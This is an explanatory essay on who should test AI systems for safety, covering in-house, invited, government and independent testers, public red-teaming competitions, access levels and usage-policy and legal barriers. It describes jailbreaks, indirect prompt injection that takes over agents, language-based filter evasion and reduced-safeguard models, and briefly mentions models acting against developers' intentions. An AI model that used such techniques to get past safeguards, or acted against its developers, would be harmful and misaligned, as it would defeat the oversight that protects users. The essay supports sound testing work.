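# Who should be able to test AI systems for safety

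## What does it mean to test an AI system for safety, and who does it now?

Testing an AI system for safety means finding out what it can do, how it behaves, and how well its protections against misuse work. The companies that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of the testing of those systems themselves. They also invite a small number of outside organisations to test, and government institutes in Britain and the United States do some testing of their own. People disagree about whether many others should be able to test, including academics, journalists, and the hospitals and small firms that buy AI, because much of what a tester needs would also help an attacker.

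A case from Singapore shows the problem from the buyer's side. Synapxe, the national health technology agency, runs an assistant that answers residents' health questions, in speech or text, using content from the public website HealthHub. Synapxe cannot see the inner workings of the large language model (a program that generates text) that the assistant is built on. Such an assistant might encourage someone to take the wrong medicine or might dismiss a serious symptom, so Synapxe had a start-up, AIDX Tech, test it. *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study from AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, describes how the testing was done.

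Synapxe first identified the risks it cared about, which were harm to health, unfairness to particular groups, malicious use, and answers that would embarrass the agency. AIDX then tested the assistant with about 500 prepared cases and 700 machine-generated ones. Some of the generated cases came from an AI agent that rewrote its question for up to ten rounds in response to the assistant's replies. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5. For example, an assistant asked how to get drunk quickly and cheaply would score 5 for declining and pointing to a support service, and 1 for supplying the method. The exercise took about four weeks and cost about US$221 in computing, excluding wages. AIDX was wary of its own results because a score of 4.9 out of 5 could still hide a critical risk if nobody had settled what "safe enough" meant, and because the artificial hostile questions often did not resemble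 what real users type.

### Evaluation and red teaming

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. *Red teaming* is a type of evaluation in which the tester tries to make the system fail, as an adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) stresses that it is only one part of a larger discipline of testing. Red teams look for mistakes that nobody has thought of yet, while a fixed list of questions measures how often a system makes mistakes that somebody has already anticipated.

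A red team has to know roughly where to look. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the task to hiring people to break into a bank. The bank would give its red team lockpicks if it feared burglars, or personnel files if it feared a smooth talker at the counter. Testers record what they are looking for in a *threat model*, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the people who might run into them. For a small firm whose AI assistant can read and send email and open company files, one threat model might describe an outsider who emails the assistant hidden instructions to send back the firm's private data. Another might describe a well-meaning user who asks a chatbot a legal question, gets a false answer and acts on it. A test designed to find the data leak will not reveal much about the bad legal advice.

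A safety test's result also depends on what the testers count. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) recounts a study of an AI aid for clinicians in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. The aid's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, most often an inappropriate medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice wholly or partly in 59% of those encounters. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. For chatbots that patients consult directly, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites safety evaluations that classed between 5% and 13% of answers as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported on a test of five public chatbots in which testers rated a fifth of the answers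 "highly problematic". The difference between these chatbot results may be due as much to the testers' definitions as to the chatbots.

### Models, products and companies

A safety test may examine a model on its own, a finished product, or the company behind them. In the HealthHub assistant, the model is one of many components. Before it writes an answer, other software turns speech into text, masks personal details, filters out hateful or violent content, checks that the question is relevant and fetches passages from the website. A sound model can still give a wrong answer if it receives the wrong passage, and a good filter can catch a bad answer.

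This is why a buyer cannot rely on the model's published test results alone. In the Singapore pilot that included HealthHub, 17 organisations that use AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* records that they mostly had to write their own tests, and rarely used off-the-shelf test sets except to check public-facing products for offensive or dangerous content. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes another example from the pilot, a Changi General Hospital tool that summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports according to American clinical guidelines. The consulting firm SoftServe tested whether the summaries were accurate and clinically safe, which a general test of the underlying model for abusive language would not have shown.

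Testing the company means looking at how it trains, secures, monitors and decides to release its systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of models alone cannot establish whether a developer is safe, since a model can do harm without being released, and thieves can steal one that passed every test. They call for *audits*, in which outsiders use confidential information to check a company's claims and measure its practices against a standard. More than 100 researchers and practitioners asked for something similar in September 2026 in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling for evaluators inside every leading AI company to examine its practices as well as its systems. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments at the end of 2025 still concentrated on the technology,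 often on the model alone.

Brundage and colleagues also hold that nobody can fully trust an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model unless that model has also been audited. That seems right, but the buyer's own test is still useful. Synapxe, for example, knew which health advice its residents would ask for, which the model's maker had no particular reason to know.

### What a tester can see

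*Safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to prevent misuse of a model. They also complicate testing. If a model refuses a tester's request for help with a cyberattack, the tester learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have helped. To find that out, the tester needs a *reduced-safeguard version*, a copy of the model with refusals or filters removed. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends such copies for estimating the upper limit of what a model can do. It also acknowledges that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a real attack.

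Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. With *black-box* access, the tester can send the model questions and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the tester can see all of the internals and change them, including by training the model further. Their proposed access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine these depths with how much the tester learns about how the model was made. A tester can have only black-box access to a version with reduced safeguards, even one that never refuses a request.

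An *attack tool* is software, or a collection of inputs, that provokes failures in a system. Testers and attackers can both use it. CSET surveyed 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation, and found that 18 could run tests directly against a model, while five gave other help, such as generating prompts. One of the 23, garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, includes a ready-made set of hostile inputs. PyRIT uses other AI systems to attack the one under test. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provides software for running an evaluation, but the tester supplies the questions.

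### The five groups of testers

In-house teams have the most access. In November 2026, OpenAI opened some of its internal resources to outside assessors and published a list that gives an idea of what its own researchers work with. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the list includes saved copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. Some facts are available only from the developer, such as where the training data came from and who screened it.

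Invited evaluators are outside organisations that test under an agreement with the developer. METR and Apollo Research, two prominent examples, study whether advanced models might act against their developers' intentions, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Invited evaluators may test a model before its public release, usually as a black box, but the agreement limits their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that even the November arrangements gave evaluators less access than an employee has.

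Government institutes have sometimes had deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In some of these collaborations, according to Brundage and colleagues, the developers shared internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. As of December 2025, outside testers, including governments, still rarely got to examine the internals of the model itself.

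Independent testers are people the developer does not employ, pay or select, such as academics, journalists, small research groups and members of the public. They normally have the same black-box access as any customer, after release and with every safeguard switched on. The exception is *open-weight* models, whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download. Anyone with enough computing power to run these models has white-box access to them.

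Independent testers do a good deal even with only a customer's access. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at release with 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of which were entirely the work of outsiders. The outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups of people more broadly and more rigorously than the developers did. However, the comparison included only peer-reviewed outside studies, which probably makes the outsiders look better. It also left out fields such as biological weapons, where invited evaluators and government institutes do much of their testing. It therefore shows what people can find with ordinary access when the harm is visible in a model's answers, but not whether that access is enough to test for other harms.

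Organisations such as Synapxe that deploy AI made by others usually can't see inside the model they bought, but they can inspect everything they built around it. If the HealthHub assistant gives a bad answer, Synapxe can check which passages the search step fetched, which no outside user can do. Many deployers lack the staff to run such checks. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health found, in survey data from 2023, that about 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy and only 44% for bias. Better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to have done both than hospitals that relied on outside developers. These models were not chatbots, and the figures are three years old, but the pattern is awkward because hospitals that buy a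 model know less about how it works and so have more need to check it.

Skill, like access, is concentrated. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming exercises, observes that the people who can carry out large-scale expert evaluations mostly work for the AI companies.

### Four things that "democratising" can mean

Calls to "democratise" AI testing run together several proposals, which it is better to keep apart:

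- anyone may use the testing tools;
- anyone may probe the models;
- more people choose what testers look for;
- everyone can read the results.

A society can have any one of these without the others. Anyone can download garak today, but it does not give them access to a model that a company has yet to release, and it is little help to someone who cannot use it. CSET notes that teams without coding skills are limited to tools with a ready-made interface, whether or not those tools fit the threat they are worried about.

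Public red-teaming events let people probe AI systems without giving them much say in how the tests are set up. In the exercises that *Reality Check* (2025) describes, members of the public with no training in attacks try to find failures that experts would miss, such as a system that breaks down in a particular dialect. They work under controlled "challenge" conditions, and whoever sets the challenge has already decided much of what counts as a failure. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) emphasises this point and favours methods in which users and affected communities help to define the harms. Some invited evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites, so readers can see results for models they had no chance to test.

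The HealthHub test mixes all four. AIDX used its own proprietary platform and could test as it did because Synapxe gave it access. The agency that deploys the model chose the risks, not the model's maker or the patients. The text of the public case study explains at length how AIDX looked for dangerous advice but gives no scores for the assistant, so residents can't learn from it how often the assistant gave such advice.

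The concern about helping attackers is strongest for tools and for access to models, especially versions with reduced safeguards. It also applies to published results when they are detailed enough to show how to get past a safeguard, and companies already withhold some details for that reason. Letting patients or small firms help decide what to test for would be of almost no help to an attacker.

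## Why should the companies that build AI not be its only testers?

Hardly anyone wants AI companies to stop testing their own systems, but people disagree about whether those tests are enough. Those who think they aren't give four main arguments. A company has reasons not to look for some failures. A few testers with similar methods miss things that a larger and more varied group would find. Outsiders know languages, professions and ways of using AI that the company's staff do not. And the public is entitled to check systems that affect it.

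*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, presents much of the case for outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that thousands of people are willing to test AI, far more than any company employs or hires to do it, and that they come from more countries, backgrounds and disciplines than a developer's staff and have no commercial ties to the developer. Companies' terms of service often forbid such testing, which is why over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. Bommasani and colleagues also expected companies to compete on safety once outsiders could check it and publish the results. They argued mostly from general reasoning and the history of other industries, so recent studies of AI testing are a useful check on their claims.

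### Conflict of interest

A company that tests its own product chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the blog Freedom to Tinker.

That is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that companies test badly. Reuel and colleagues provide some evidence. They compared developers' release reports with later outside studies, scoring each source from 0 to 3 for how fully it described evaluations of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Release reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison is probably unfair to developers, because a release report scores zero for every subject it leaves out, while an outside study was included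 only if it evaluated at least one. The scores also measure how fully a source describes its tests, and a company may run good tests that it never publishes.

In one of ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with people at AI developers, the interviewee said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often ran only if they helped to sell the product, affected some other business measure or were legally required. Another interviewee said that companies reported nothing about the environment because they didn't want to look bad. The published reports fit these remarks. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and Google's and Anthropic's reports also became less detailed over time.

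Ten anonymous interviews can't establish how common such decisions are, but they do suggest that self-interest affects some subjects much more than others. Developers covered offensive content most consistently, and interviewees explained that an abusive chatbot embarrasses its maker. So a company has a strong incentive to test for failures that would make headlines or drive customers away. It has much less incentive to look for harm to non-customers, or for harm that nobody would trace back to it. Outside testing is most valuable for those harms, if the tester does not depend on the developer for money or access, as invited evaluators often do.

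### Numbers and variety

Two public competitions give an idea of what large numbers of testers can do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) break the policies they were supposed to follow. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed on every type of behaviour the organisers had chosen.

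Those numbers are large, but they do not show that the competition needed to be so large. The average participant made 900 attempts and succeeded 31 times, so ten average participants would have had about 310 successes, more than enough to prove that the agents were unsafe. A larger crowd is useful if it finds different weaknesses, but the number of successes doesn't show how many it found. A second competition, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies, tested whether instructions hidden in the material an agent reads could take control of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) records 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants on 13 models, after the organisers had removed exact duplicates, though attacks that aren't identical can still exploit the same weakness.

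Suppose each tester has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, independent of whether the others find it. The chance that ten testers all miss the flaw is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one of them finds it about 40% of the time. With a hundred testers, that rises to about 99%. On these assumptions, a company could find nearly every flaw just by adding testers.

Now suppose that the testers all use the same methods, which cannot detect 60% of flaws. Each tester has a 12.5% chance of finding each of the other flaws. A single tester still finds 5% of all flaws on average (40% × 12.5%), so nobody looking at testers one at a time would notice a change. But ten testers now find only 29% of the flaws, which is 0.4 × (1 − 0.875¹⁰), and a hundred find about 40%, the most that any number of testers could find with these methods.

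Suppose instead that the company keeps its first ten testers and adds ten who use different methods. The new testers are just as good and have as many blind spots, but theirs are unrelated to the first group's. The twenty testers find about 50% of the flaws, more than the hundred who all work alike. In reality the gain would be smaller, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see and the two groups' blind spots would overlap. No one knows what share of flaws a typical in-house team cannot see, but if it is near 60%, recruiting testers who use different methods is a much better use of money than recruiting more of the same.

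Testers with very different backgrounds can still share blind spots if they all follow the same instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from little more than a request to make the AI behave badly to several hundred words of rules and strategies. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each version against five open-weight models, keeping everything else the same. Across 22,500 attacks, instructions that described the harm either very broadly or very precisely produced more successes than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined it.

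People may not respond to wording as an AI attacker does, so these effects may not carry over to human volunteers. But Feffer and colleagues also point out that instructions limit the harms an exercise can find. A thousand people told to look for dangerous medical advice are unlikely to report a privacy problem. Variety among testers therefore helps most when they have some freedom to decide what to look for.

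### Languages, professions and uses

The best-known evidence that safeguards fail in languages with little training data dates from 2023, when Yong and colleagues used such languages to get past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Developers have since done a lot to address this. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that figure and a more recent result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap is much smaller than in 2023, although some of the change is due to the different model and requests.

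For some larger models, the effect of language has reversed. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, tested models on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. They varied the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting, so that a request about an American military site could become one about a Korean site. Models generally produced less harmful content in Korean than in English, but for some models, moving the scenario to Korea partly cancelled this reduction. A tester who only translated English questions would have missed the role of the setting. When the researchers asked for the harmful content directly, without tricks to get round refusals, open-source models produced more of it in Korean than in English. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) describes some ways of evading filters in Chinese that depend on the writing system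 or on words that sound alike, which a translated English test would not include.

The testers don't have to be outsiders. Scale AI, a company, and South Korea's AI safety institute recruited native Korean speakers to help produce *ROK-FORTRESS*, and an AI developer could recruit them too. But a company has to know that it needs a certain kind of knowledge before it can hire someone who has it. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examined a prejudice that few people in California will have heard of, the belief in South Korea that graduates of universities outside Seoul are inferior. Twenty such graduates tried to get language models to express the stereotype, using their own experiences of discrimination to work out what to ask. The study included no testers from outside the stereotyped group, so it does not show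 how much they would have missed. Participants reported stress and worse feelings about their own group, although many also felt that they had helped to protect it. They received US$38 for a session of two hours or more.

Some of the clearest findings have come from testers with professional knowledge. ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives the public advice about their health, including how soon to see a doctor. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues wrote 60 descriptions of patients, and three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each description, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, it advised seeing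 a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to an emergency department.

ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 33 of 64 responses about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of those errors concerned asthma. It missed none in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, so the results don't show that it misses half of all emergencies. It seems to struggle with patients who are getting worse but do not yet look desperately ill, which is the sort of case that an emergency doctor would think to include in a test.

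The same researchers found a second fault that is harder to excuse. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis helpline to people who talk of suicide. A fictional 27-year-old who mentioned suicidal thoughts and a method got the banner in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood-test results to the description, the banner disappeared from all 16. Only four of a wider set of 14 descriptions triggered the banner, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that this was the reverse of the real clinical risk. OpenAI had its own health test, HealthBench, which covers emergencies. Either OpenAI's staff missed these faults or they knew of them and launched anyway, and either is a good reason for somebody else to test.

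Journalists have also tested how AI assistants handle news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reported that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major factual errors. The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since AI assistants compete with them for the public's attention. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant gets the news wrong or credits the wrong source.

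The people who use a system can also reveal failures that experts overlook. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers had members of the public work through medical scenarios with a chatbot, then compared their results with the models' scores on medical licensing exam questions. The models' exam scores were higher than the participants' results in 26 of 30 comparisons. Those scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help, so a developer who relied on them would have had little idea which models would be less helpful to users.

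The researchers also tried replacing real users with AI systems that simulate them. The chatbots did better with simulated users than with real ones, and the simulated results only weakly predicted the real ones. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which describes a tool for testing AI from the viewpoint of invented characters, likewise treats those characters as an approximation of real perspectives, not a substitute for them. Simulated users are cheap, can run continuously and may well reveal useful failures, but for now they are a poor reason to leave out real users.

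### Public exercises and the public's claim

Some organisers have tried to bring the general public into testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024. The first, a pilot for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel assistant get its facts wrong, and a film guide give away endings. For the second, held at a security conference, the organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers to test office software from four companies. In the third, run with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, participants looked for bias in nine countries and languages and produced data for building new tests.

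The organisers argue that such events correct two faults of in-house red teaming: developers define the harms themselves, and their testers are too alike. Their exercises show that a public body can recruit hundreds of testers and that people outside AI companies can do the work. But the organisers don't report how many serious failures the public found that in-house teams had missed, which would be the best evidence for their argument. The first exercise also concerned fairly mild failures, such as spoiling the end of a film. This is a reasonable way to practise, but it reveals little about whether the public could find dangerous failures.

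Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, raised a different objection after interviewing 26 people and observing three public events. The public tests a system only after the company has built it, and has no say in whether it should exist or what it should be for. The researchers ask whether such events protect the public or use it as a resource, since participants do work that benefits the developer. They also think that prompting a chatbot until it misbehaves is too narrow a test, because many failures come from the organisation that built the system or the setting where people use it. They still see value in the events as education, because people who have watched a chatbot fail learn to be careful with it.

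This objection leads to the fourth argument, that people have a claim to check systems that affect them. Unlike the other three, this argument would still hold if in-house teams became honest, varied and knowledgeable enough to find every flaw. A patient whose hospital relies on an AI system may reasonably want someone other than its maker to confirm that it is safe, just as shareholders want an outside auditor even when the accounts are correct.

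Even so, this does not mean that every patient should be able to test the system. Most people rely on a regulator to examine the evidence for their medicines rather than testing them themselves. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a similar approach for health chatbots, with safety checks before release like those for medical devices. The public's claim most strongly supports having testers who answer to the public, published results, and a say in what counts as harm. It only weakly supports giving everyone access to the most capable models, because one person's wish to check a system does not outweigh the risk to everyone else if access also helps attackers. But people may fairly insist on checking for themselves where no regulator does so or where the official testers depend on the companies.

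### What in-house teams do better

A company's own testers have advantages that outsiders can't match. They know how their colleagues built the system, they can test it before anyone uses it, and they can get faults fixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results on ChatGPT Health less than seven weeks after its launch, which is very fast for medical research, but the public had been using the feature all that time. The researchers also had to infer how the crisis banner behaved from hundreds of responses, whereas an OpenAI engineer could have looked up what triggered it. Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's AI red team, said at the 2024 workshop that knowing a product well helps testers understand the harm it might do. Her team also worked with outside experts on particular harms, so a company can get some variety without letting everyone test its systems, though it still chooses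 the experts.

Critics of outside testing also complain that the quality of reports varies. For example, according to Digital Health Insights, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the ChatGPT Health study but objected that the researchers judged the tool's reply to a single message, whereas people are meant to have a conversation with it and answer its questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also attributes part of the failure to the test's design. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, and they acknowledge that it might have given more qualified advice in an ordinary conversation.

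*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* appears to contradict the findings of Ramaswamy and colleagues. In it, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. But it tested ordinary ChatGPT on only five emergencies, with conditions such as stroke and sepsis. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no errors with textbook emergencies, so both results may be right. OpenAI's objection is somewhat convincing for the asthma cases, where a follow-up question might have revealed the danger, but much less so for the crisis banner, which should appear as soon as somebody mentions suicide and a method.

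Working through a dispute like this takes expert time, and a company that invites everyone to test will receive many reports. Spending ten minutes on each of the 62,000 successes in the larger of the two competitions would take one person over 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Many reports would describe the same weakness. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told the 2024 workshop that there was no clear way to know which outside evaluators to trust, and on which subjects. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that testers also may not know whom to tell when a flaw affects both a model's developer and the businesses that build on the model.

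These problems are a good reason to organise outside testing better. The organisers of the competition on hidden instructions removed exact duplicates before they counted successes, and an organiser could do the same before passing reports to a developer. Specialists can check medical claims before anyone publishes them. But if the developer alone decides which outside reports deserve attention, it can set aside the ones that embarrass it, and the public again has to trust the company's judgement of its own product.

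## Are outsiders allowed to test, and would legal protection help?

Independent testers usually work through an ordinary customer account. To open one, they have to accept the developer's *usage policy*, which sets the rules for using its AI. The policy is part of the terms of service, which are a contract, so the company can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules and may be able to sue. Companies write these rules mainly to stop misuse, but safety testers often have to type the same prompts as someone misusing the AI.

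The obvious way for a researcher to test whether a chatbot would tell a teenager how to hide self-harm from his parents is to ask it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to ask its model, Claude, for such instructions, so the test appears to break the rules even if Claude refuses to answer. Anthropic also forbids *jailbreaking* (getting a model to produce something it is supposed to refuse) "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

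OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". The policies don't define unsolicited safety testing, which could mean any uninvited testing of ChatGPT, or only using ChatGPT to test somebody else's system without permission. They also allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", but in a passage about training rival models. A doctor who checks how often ChatGPT misses an emergency therefore can't be sure whether her test is allowed. The ban on circumventing safeguards is clearer, and rules out jailbreaking for everyone except the partners to whom OpenAI grants exceptions case by case.

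### What a suspension costs

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues described how such rules affect researchers, drawing partly on their own experience of testing AI models. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

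The paper does describe one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its 23 authors. He had found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

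Losing the money probably matters less to a researcher than losing the account, because a ban over one test also stops her using the account for all her other work. Anthropic's current rules forbid her to get round the ban by opening a second account or using a colleague's. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) advises research groups to share a single account, and warns that the company acts when an organisation's proportion of rule-breaking prompts passes a certain threshold. A student who spends a week on jailbreaks could therefore get everyone in her laboratory cut off.

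According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers responded to this risk by choosing milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or by waiting to see what happened to whoever went first. Some showed their results only to close contacts. There is a precedent in social media research. The paper cites a 2023 news report which found that over 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them.

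It is hard to tell how much AI research the rules have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who had chosen to test AI, so they heard least from people the rules had deterred. They also listed many published jailbreaking studies and described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, so plenty of outside testing clearly goes on despite the rules. The rules probably have more influence on who does the testing and which models they test than on whether testing happens at all. Many researchers used Meta's Llama 2, for example, because they could run this open-weight model on their own computers without risking an account. But a test of Llama 2 is a poor guide to the safeguards on ChatGPT, which far more people were using.

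### From seven companies in 2024 to the rules today

Longpre and colleagues also compared seven companies' policies from early 2024. All seven had a usage policy that restricted what testers could do. The companies differed in what they promised researchers and in what they did after blocking or suspending someone.

| Company | Legal promise covering safety research | Explained why it blocked a request | Offered an appeal |
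|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, but its scope was unclear | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | No, security research only | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta | No, security research only | No | No |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No, but it allowed stress testing if testers reported harmful results | No | No |

Security research here meant looking for traditional flaws, such as a way into somebody else's account. Anthropic and Meta gave some protection to researchers who found such flaws, but none to those who got a model to produce hate speech. Even this protection was weak, because both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI had broadened its promise to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, which suggests that at least one company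 was open to persuasion.

Several members of the group announced the March 2024 open letter on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. Hundreds of people signed it, so the complaint was shared well beyond the paper's authors.

Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have opened more official routes for testers. OpenAI's policies are harder to piece together than Anthropic's. In late 2025, OpenAI promised legal protection for "model issues research" in the rules of its security *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws. It also said that these rules overrode any conflicting agreement, which would seem to include its usage policy. A jailbreaker who followed the bounty's rules could therefore argue that she was legally protected, even though the usage policy forbids what she did. But she would have to keep her findings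 confidential until OpenAI released them, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

The bounty paid nothing for jailbreaks, on the grounds that they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a second scheme for safety problems. It pays, for example, for hostile text that takes control of someone's AI agent at least half the time. It also excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms. Its private biology programme offers up to $50,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions.

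Independent testers can apply to Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, which gives successful applicants $1,000 of free use but doesn't exempt them from the usage policy. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to the ones it rejects. A researcher who needs an exemption must already be working closely with an Anthropic employee, who can ask for internal approval. Longpre and colleagues had complained in 2024 that access often seemed to depend on knowing someone at the company, and Anthropic has made this a written condition for exemptions.

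Jailbreak researchers who know nobody at Anthropic can apply to its bounty programme instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed, harmful information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's latest model with its current safeguards. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not describe a jailbreak to anyone outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

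Secrecy is reasonable for tests involving biological weapons, and a bounty gets dangerous flaws reported quickly to the people who can fix them. Bounties are less useful for informing the public, who learn what testers found only if the company agrees. They also don't help someone who wants to jailbreak a model to study, for example, how it stereotypes a minority. In all these schemes the developer chooses who may take part, so a tester who gets permission is no longer fully independent and is closer to an invited evaluator.

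Anthropic still keeps the discretion that Longpre and colleagues criticised. The phrase "final and sole discretion" appears in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers conventional security flaws, and in the rules of its security bounty. In the bounty rules, Anthropic also asks anyone who comes across a jailbreak to email enough detail for the company to reproduce it. This is sensible, but anyone who looked for the jailbreak without permission would be admitting to a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic promises in both documents to presume good faith in people who follow its rules, and a company has little to gain from punishing someone who reports a flaw privately. The discretion matters more to a researcher who plans to publish something embarrassing to the company.

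### Two American laws

In the United States, a company could sue a tester for breach of contract, but two federal laws worry researchers more. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. Many violations are also crimes. Congress wrote the Act with hackers in mind, and it is not obvious how it applies to a paying customer who types a forbidden question into a chatbot.

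The Supreme Court made such a claim harder in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that people who are entitled to access information do not exceed their authorisation merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreaker with a valid account can argue that the ruling covers her. Someone who returned under a false name after a ban would have a weaker argument.

The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. An AI company might claim that its software is a copyrighted work and that its filters or account controls are such measures. A violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, but companies can sue over other violations.

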